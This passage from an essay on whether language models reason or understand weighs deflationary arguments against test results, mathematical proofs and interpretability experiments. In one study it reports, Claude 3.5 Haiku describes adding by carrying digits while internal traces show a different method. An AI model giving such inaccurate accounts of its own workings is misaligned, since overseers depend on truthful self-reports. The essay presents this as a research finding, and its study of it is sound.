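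| Passed, and the mechanism is not there | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The leak and the mechanism each fully explain the pass, but the leak lowers the probability of C and the mechanism raises it, because a leak is just as likely in a model without C, while the mechanism is found mostly in models with C. So before deciding that a discovery discredits a capacity, we should compare how often the success and the discovery would occur together in systems with the capacity and in systems without it.

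"It multiplies matrices" is true of every language model, whether or not it has C, so learning this doesn't change the probability that a model has C.

Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, describe the same two patterns with imaginary mosquitoes that carry a fever. Suppose you have the fever, and one species' bite is certain to cause it. Learning that this species bit you returns the probability that another species also bit you to what it was before you knew about the fever. But if the two species rarely bite and nearly always do so together, learning that one bit you can make it more likely that the other did too. They also note that people usually adjust their beliefs less than they should when they learn of a rival cause. If so, many people will still trust a test score too much after hearing about a leak.

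A rival explanation lowers the probability of C by less if it makes passing less likely. If a model without C had only a 60 per cent chance of passing after seeing the questions, learning of the leak would lower the probability of C from 0.55 to 0.42, which is still above 0.30.

In real disputes nobody knows these numbers, and people would disagree most about the 90 and 10 per cent. An inflationist may expect a system that reasons to have a circuit that tracks which statements follow from which. A deflationist may say that systems without any reasoning would often have one too. They disagree about what reasoning is, and the calculation doesn't settle that.

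### Brittle performance

Many deflationists argue from models' failures. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a model to a student who does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor may suspect that he memorised the answers. As they set out the argument, a model that has a capacity should do well on any type of task for which that capacity is enough. If the model fails one of these tasks, we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

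This is a much better argument than "it just predicts the next token", because it relies on behavior that is more likely in a model without the capacity. The first step is too strong, since people who can add still make mistakes. It is enough that a system with the capacity should fail less often than one without it. How much a failure matters then depends on the size of that difference.

A well-known example is a riddle in which a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon looks at the boy and says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models kept giving this answer even when someone changed the riddle so that the mother died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man.

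This is good evidence that those models were matching the riddle to a familiar answer, so solving the original riddle was poor evidence of reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to the Moses illusion, in which people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. We don't conclude that these people can't reason about the Bible. The comparison is fair, but few people would miss the mother's death in the altered riddle, as Grzankowski and colleagues more or less admit. A more informative test would be whether a model corrects itself when asked to reread the question, as most people do with Moses.

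Models also had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters inside them. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore regard the mistake as closer to a problem of perception than of thought. They use Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. For example, someone who knows English grammar may still garble a sentence when tired.

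Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model that can count would fail this question 80 per cent of the time because of tokens, and one that can't would fail 90 per cent of the time. A failure lowers the probability that the model can count only from 0.30 to 0.28. If we type the word with spaces between the letters, a model that can count might fail 5 per cent of the time, while one that can't would still fail 90 per cent of the time. A failure would then lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.02.

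The competence reply can be abused, because someone can always say that the ability was there and something got in the way. Anyone who offers this excuse should therefore make a prediction that can be tested. If tokens are the problem, spelling the word out should fix it, and if it doesn't, the excuse fails. Von Osten's excuse was the horse's sharp hearing, which Pfungst could test.

Leaked test questions cause a similar difficulty. Companies rarely publish their training text, so outsiders usually can't check whether a test was in it, and the safest solution is to write new questions. But it isn't obvious how new a question has to be. Changing the names in a story about false beliefs leaves most of the story unchanged, while a different situation may require skills that the original didn't. Grzankowski and colleagues say that deflationists should ideally be able to say where to draw the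 line. Inflationists need an answer too, since they rely on the models' successes.

### What failures on easy questions show

Recent evidence on brittleness comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind. The group tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in families of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the group required consistent success across repeated tries and related questions, the same five averaged 86 per cent.

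This is a weakness, particularly for anyone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised. But a model that was right 97 per cent of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴), so occasional slips would account for much of the drop. The five best models also solved every family at least once, which would be surprising if they completely lacked one of the abilities involved. Hans, by contrast, went from 29 correct answers to 3 when Pfungst made sure that nobody knew the sum.

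One of the weaker models, by contrast, solved nearly every family at least once but fewer than one in five consistently, so a single correct answer from it is a poor predictor of how it will do on the next question.

Kelly and colleagues chose their questions in a way that makes models look worse than they would on easy questions in general. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also found that 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and that giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text. On these questions, as with "strawberry", models may have more trouble taking in the question than working out the answer. This makes the failures weaker evidence that models can't reason, though it doesn't make the models more reliable.

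### Reports of experience

A deflationist has a much stronger case when a language model says that it feels pain or enjoys a conversation. Grzankowski and colleagues, who reject most deflationary arguments, accept that something other than feeling could explain these statements. The training text is full of people describing what they feel, and a model trained to continue such text would plausibly produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

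This resembles the leaked test. If a model with experiences and one without them are equally likely to give the report, our estimate of the chance that the model has experiences should go back to what it was before the model spoke. That estimate was close to zero for some people and higher for others.

The same argument is much weaker against reasoning, although the training text is full of reasoning too. When a model solves a new puzzle, we can check the answer, and copying phrases from old puzzles will often produce a wrong one. We have no such check for a description of pain, which can be convincing even if there is no pain behind it. We can also compare a model's account of how it added two numbers with what happened inside it, but nobody knows what internal activity would show that a report of pain was true.

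Discrediting a model's claims to have experiences doesn't show that it has none. If a witness is reading from a statement that someone else wrote, his testimony is weak evidence, but the robbery may still have happened. To show that models lack experience, a deflationist would need a separate argument, such as that experience requires a body. Developers can also train a model to deny having experiences, and its denials would then be no better as evidence than its claims.

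The rival explanation would be weaker for a model that had never read anything about experience. If developers removed every description of experience from the training text and the model still described an inner life, we would have to explain where its descriptions came from. Removing all such text would be very hard, because people mention their feelings in almost everything they write.

### The chess program

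*Seven Perspectives on LLMs*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, describes how people react to chess programs. At first a program seems to understand the game, but once someone explains its search algorithm, people feel that the intelligence has been "deflated or explained away".

A traditional chess program looks at each move it could make, each reply its opponent could make, and so on for several moves. It scores the resulting positions using rules about things like captured pieces and king safety. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. A method called alpha-beta pruning saves time. If the program already has a move that keeps the game level, and finds that a second move would let the opponent win its queen for nothing, it can drop the second move without examining the opponent's other replies.

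The program plays just as well after we learn that it works by search. We believe it is good at chess partly because it is, and the search explains how it has that skill. If "understands chess" means being able to find strong moves in unfamiliar positions, the explanation doesn't discredit the claim that the program understands chess.

But people often also expected, understandably, that a winning chess program would resemble a human grandmaster, who considers only a few promising moves, can usually explain the plan behind them, and can hold a conversation. Search wins games without any of this, so once we know the program uses search, its wins are no longer evidence that it has plans it could explain or any ability outside chess. In the same way, passing a test is no longer evidence of knowledge once we learn that the test was leaked. Some of the disappointment may also be like what Keats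 felt about the rainbow, where the only thing lost was a mystery.

*Seven Perspectives on LLMs* suggests that this deflation is less justified for language models. One reason to agree is that programmers wrote the chess program's search, so describing the search tells us how the program chooses a move. Saying that a language model predicts the next token is more like saying that the chess program outputs a legal move. Nobody wrote the method a language model uses to choose its words, so researchers have to test the model on new problems or look inside it to find out whether its method is as narrow as the chess program's.

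## What tests and studies of models' internals have found

A good test can settle whether a language model can do something, because that is a question about its output. Whether the model reasons or understands while doing it may also depend on how it produces that output. The linguists Futrell and Mahowald think we can learn about language from language models (*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, 2026), and some of their critics point out that a system can match human behaviour without using the same method. The strongest recent evidence about what models can do comes from mathematics, but we can learn very little from it about how they do it.

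### The proofs of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes him saying he discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. The hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. If each whole number x above 2 had an independent chance of 1/ln x of being prime, the number of primes up to n would differ from its expected value by at most about √n times a slowly growing factor. The hypothesis says that the real primes stay within the same limit.

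A written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published it only as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The next day, other Lean users certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that the code ran without errors for dozens of people, and that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. This last step mattered because Lean has had bugs that let through proofs of 0 = 1, as Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out. (He later had to explain that the title was sarcastic.)

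Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, on 23 November, and OpenAI released one later the same day. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of a huge number of products and still differ only in the signs. There is a fast way to compute the determinant, but computer scientists had suspected since the late 1970s that there is none for the permanent.

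Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some positive constant c and all large n. A polynomial n^k equals 2^(k log n), and for any k, c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and that both proofs come with Lean versions. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in his field "for now", but he thinks P versus NP is still far from being solved.

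Nobody had a proof for the model to copy, which rules out the usual rival explanation for a model's success, that it had seen the answer. Lean accepts or rejects each step mechanically, so a sympathetic reader didn't supply the meaning either. A person might still have supplied the ideas. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude for months, so that proof shows what an expert and a model can do together. The same report mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Aaronson also quotes three computer scientists who solved an old problem about finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, and who say that AI generated the main ideas of their paper with "minimal human intellectual intervention".

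A proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it, so "it just predicts the next token" is no reason to doubt that models can do research mathematics. If "reasoning" means finding sound arguments for things nobody had proved before, these results show that models reason. Many deflationists use the word to mean something more specific about how the argument was found, which Lean doesn't check.

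### Why researchers intervene

Researchers who look inside a network often start with correlations. They record its activity on many sentences and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as sentence length from that activity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a large body of such findings from 2016 to 2019 in their survey of interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They add that researchers still need to think carefully about what the presence of information in a network shows.

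A network can carry information without using it. You can judge roughly how recently someone drove a car from the temperature of its bonnet, but warming the bonnet won't move the car. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that any network that predicts well will have some internal states that correlate with whatever produced its data, because it couldn't compress the data efficiently otherwise.

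To test whether a network uses information it contains, researchers change its internal activity and see whether the output changes as they predicted. Pfungst tested the horse Clever Hans in much the same way. He stayed bent forward, and Hans answered 3 + 4 with 14 taps. Yudkowsky's test is about causes, so intervening is also the most direct way to apply it.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents some property of the input or output. As Beckmann and Queloz describe it, this one responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It reached full strength only when the bridge was mentioned or shown, so it wasn't simply a feature for bridges or landmarks. These findings were still correlations. The researchers then changed the feature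 directly, fixing it at ten times its normal maximum, and asked the model about its physical form. The model normally said that it had none, but with the feature fixed at this level it said, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

The feature can clearly drive what the model writes, but it never reaches ten times its maximum in ordinary use, so we learn less about its effect at normal strength.

### Capitals and rhymes

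In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made more precise changes to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million features and used it to trace how the model might have reached an answer. They then tested the trace by changing those features in the original model.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A trace of the model's internal features suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a question about Oakland, the model wrote "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that change, though the researchers also found such a link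 working alongside the two-step route.

Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs one token at a time, but it can represent possible rhymes for a line of verse before it begins the line. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". Suppressing it at other tokens had no effect.

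Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after a line about boxes of books it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." In these cases the last word was set first and shaped the words before it, though the model still output one token at a time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model improvised in the other poems or made plans that their tools missed.

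In another Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, a task that is purely next-token prediction. The model has to work out how wide the lines are, how many characters the current line already has and whether the next word will fit. As with "strawberry", it has to do this without seeing the characters.

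Gurnee and colleagues found that the network's activity moves along a curve as the number of characters in a line rises. Parts of the network rotate this curve against another that represents the line width, and this rotation gives the number of characters left. The network then compares that number with the length of the next word. Scott Alexander uses this study to support his point about levels of optimization. "It predicts the next token" describes the task accurately, but nobody could have guessed the rotating curves from that description. However, counting characters is weak evidence of understanding.

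### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, it combined two calculations. One set of features estimated that the answer was near 92. Another set dealt only with the last digits, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. The model didn't recall a stored answer or add the digits and carry the one, which are the two methods we might expect a network to use.

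The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts with no visible sum. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A table of memorised sums would not explain this, because the model first has to detect that the citation requires addition.

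The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn at school. But their trace of how it got 95 showed the two routes again and no carrying.

By Yudkowsky's test, the experiment explains the model's ability to add, because the correct account of why it answers 95 includes a procedure that combines the two numbers. The experiment also explains away the model's description of carrying. The model produces that description because people in its training text explain sums that way, and it would do so whether or not it had carried anything. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain a method by simulating explanations in its training text, and learns to do the sum through a different process.

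The story is partly true, since the model does look up 6 + 9 in something like a memorised table, as many people do. The traces leave out much of what the network does, so the evidence that it doesn't carry is weaker than the evidence that it uses the two routes.

### Findings that favour deflation

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues located the parts of several language models that account for most of their success at basic arithmetic. Inside these parts, a small number of neurons each followed a simple rule, such as responding when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. For 226 − 68, one neuron might make answers between 150 and 180 more likely, while another does the same for answers that end in 8. No single neuron works out the answer, but enough of them together pick out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude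 that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

If reasoning requires a general rule, the model's use of a collection of heuristics to add is evidence that it isn't reasoning. Someone who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length, given enough paper, but there is no reason to expect the heuristics to work far outside the range of numbers in training. They are also evidence against the claim that the model is a parrot repeating sums it has seen. The two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku are heuristics too, so the two studies differ more in tone than in findings.

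In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether good prediction requires a coherent picture of the world. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The networks proposed legal turns almost every time and did well on existing tests for a world model.

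Vafa and colleagues then used stricter tests. A network with a proper map should allow the same onward routes after any two routes that end at the same intersection, and it should tell apart routes that end at different ones. The networks often failed. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' directions, it contained streets that don't and couldn't exist. One network nearly always reached its destination on ordinary trips, but only about two-thirds of the time when the researchers forced random detours at 1 per cent of turns.

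A network can predict ordinary routes almost perfectly without a coherent map. However, the networks tested had seen only directions, and what a network learns depends a good deal on its training data. One trained on random wandering coped much better with detours than those trained on efficient routes.

What a model learns also depends on its training task, and Futrell and Mahowald give an example from grammar. To turn "the dog that can bark will sleep" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A cruder rule would move the first auxiliary verb, "can", and produce nonsense. In 2018 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older design, learned the cruder rule from examples that fitted both. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues later used the same training data but changed the objective to ordinary next-token prediction,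 and their models learned the correct rule. Deflationists often cite that objective as the reason a model could learn only surface patterns.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose a way to sort such findings. They start from an idea common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and distinguish three tiers:

| Tier | What the model has inside | Example |
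|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | One feature that unites the many ways of referring to a thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Connections between features that represent facts, and that keep track of changes | Michael Jordan is a basketball player |
| Principled understanding | A compact circuit that captures the rule behind many facts, in place of memorised cases | Networks that suddenly generalise after long training |

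The last example is known as grokking. A researcher discovered it after leaving a training run going over a holiday. For a long time the network seemed only to memorise its examples, and then it abruptly began to get new ones right. The network's internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as it would if a short rule had replaced a long list.

The swap from Texas to California is good evidence for the second tier of this scheme. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition doesn't seem to reach the third tier, since it combines several rough methods. But a deflationist who thinks understanding requires a body, or a history of talking with people, can accept the results of all these experiments and still reject the scheme.

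Beckmann and Queloz also stress that deeper mechanisms exist alongside shallow ones. A single model may recite memorised passages, rely on counts of word sequences and follow a general rule, so they ask which mechanism is at work in a given task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares a model to a jury whose members change every morning. Each panel leaves notes for the next, some expert and some careless, and the last panel gives a single verdict.

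We can usually assume that a person who explains a subject well can also apply it well, but Queloz and Beckmann think this assumption is risky with models. Several poor mechanisms may happen to produce a good answer, and faulty ones may override a sound one. Brittle performance is therefore weaker evidence that a sound mechanism is missing in a model than in a person, and one impressive answer from a model is weaker evidence that the next will be as good.

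Queloz and Beckmann also argue that deflationists need the concept of understanding. Suppose a model suggests a surprising diagnosis. The doctor may know that it scores 95 per cent on a medical test, but a model that relied on shortcuts could get the same score. She needs to know whether it is responding to the causes of the disease or to superficial features of the case. A deflationist can call both pattern-matching, but once he separates the trustworthy kind from the other, they say, he is using the concept of understanding under a different name.

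He could reply that he has brought back only part of it, since a barometer responds to a real cause of the weather and nobody says it understands the weather. But he would still have to admit that the doctor can't learn what she needs to know from "it's only pattern-matching".

### Can the tools find structure that isn't there?

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) worry that researchers who look inside a model build a simplified substitute for it and then mistake their own concepts for the model's. A feature is labelled "rabbit", for instance, because someone read the passages in which it was active and chose that name.

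Interventions answer part of this objection. Replacing "Texas" with "California" produced "Sacramento", which should not have happened if "Texas" were only a name in the researchers' heads. But a pattern of activity can affect the output and still be mislabeled. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" into one poem, the line ended with "a timid hare", so that feature may represent a kind of animal more than a word. McDermott's advice about the loop called "UNDERSTAND" therefore applies to features too.

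Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before they measured the effects, which makes it harder to fit the labels to the results. They say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say that they published the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Their way of intervening guaranteed that some changes inside the network would agree with their traces, so they give most weight to changes in what the model wrote.

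Barez and colleagues list further problems, including features that change when researchers retrain the tool from a different random starting point. They say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the most serious safety problems. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their stand-in captures the original model incompletely and imperfectly, and that even their most complex traces simplify the original.

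Because these tools are so incomplete, finding a mechanism and confirming it with interventions is much better evidence than failing to find one. One good experiment can refute the claim that nothing inside a model represents Texas, but experiments of this kind can't yet establish that a model lacks any understanding of medicine. The experiments on language models described here also used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how the much more capable models of November 2026 found their proofs.
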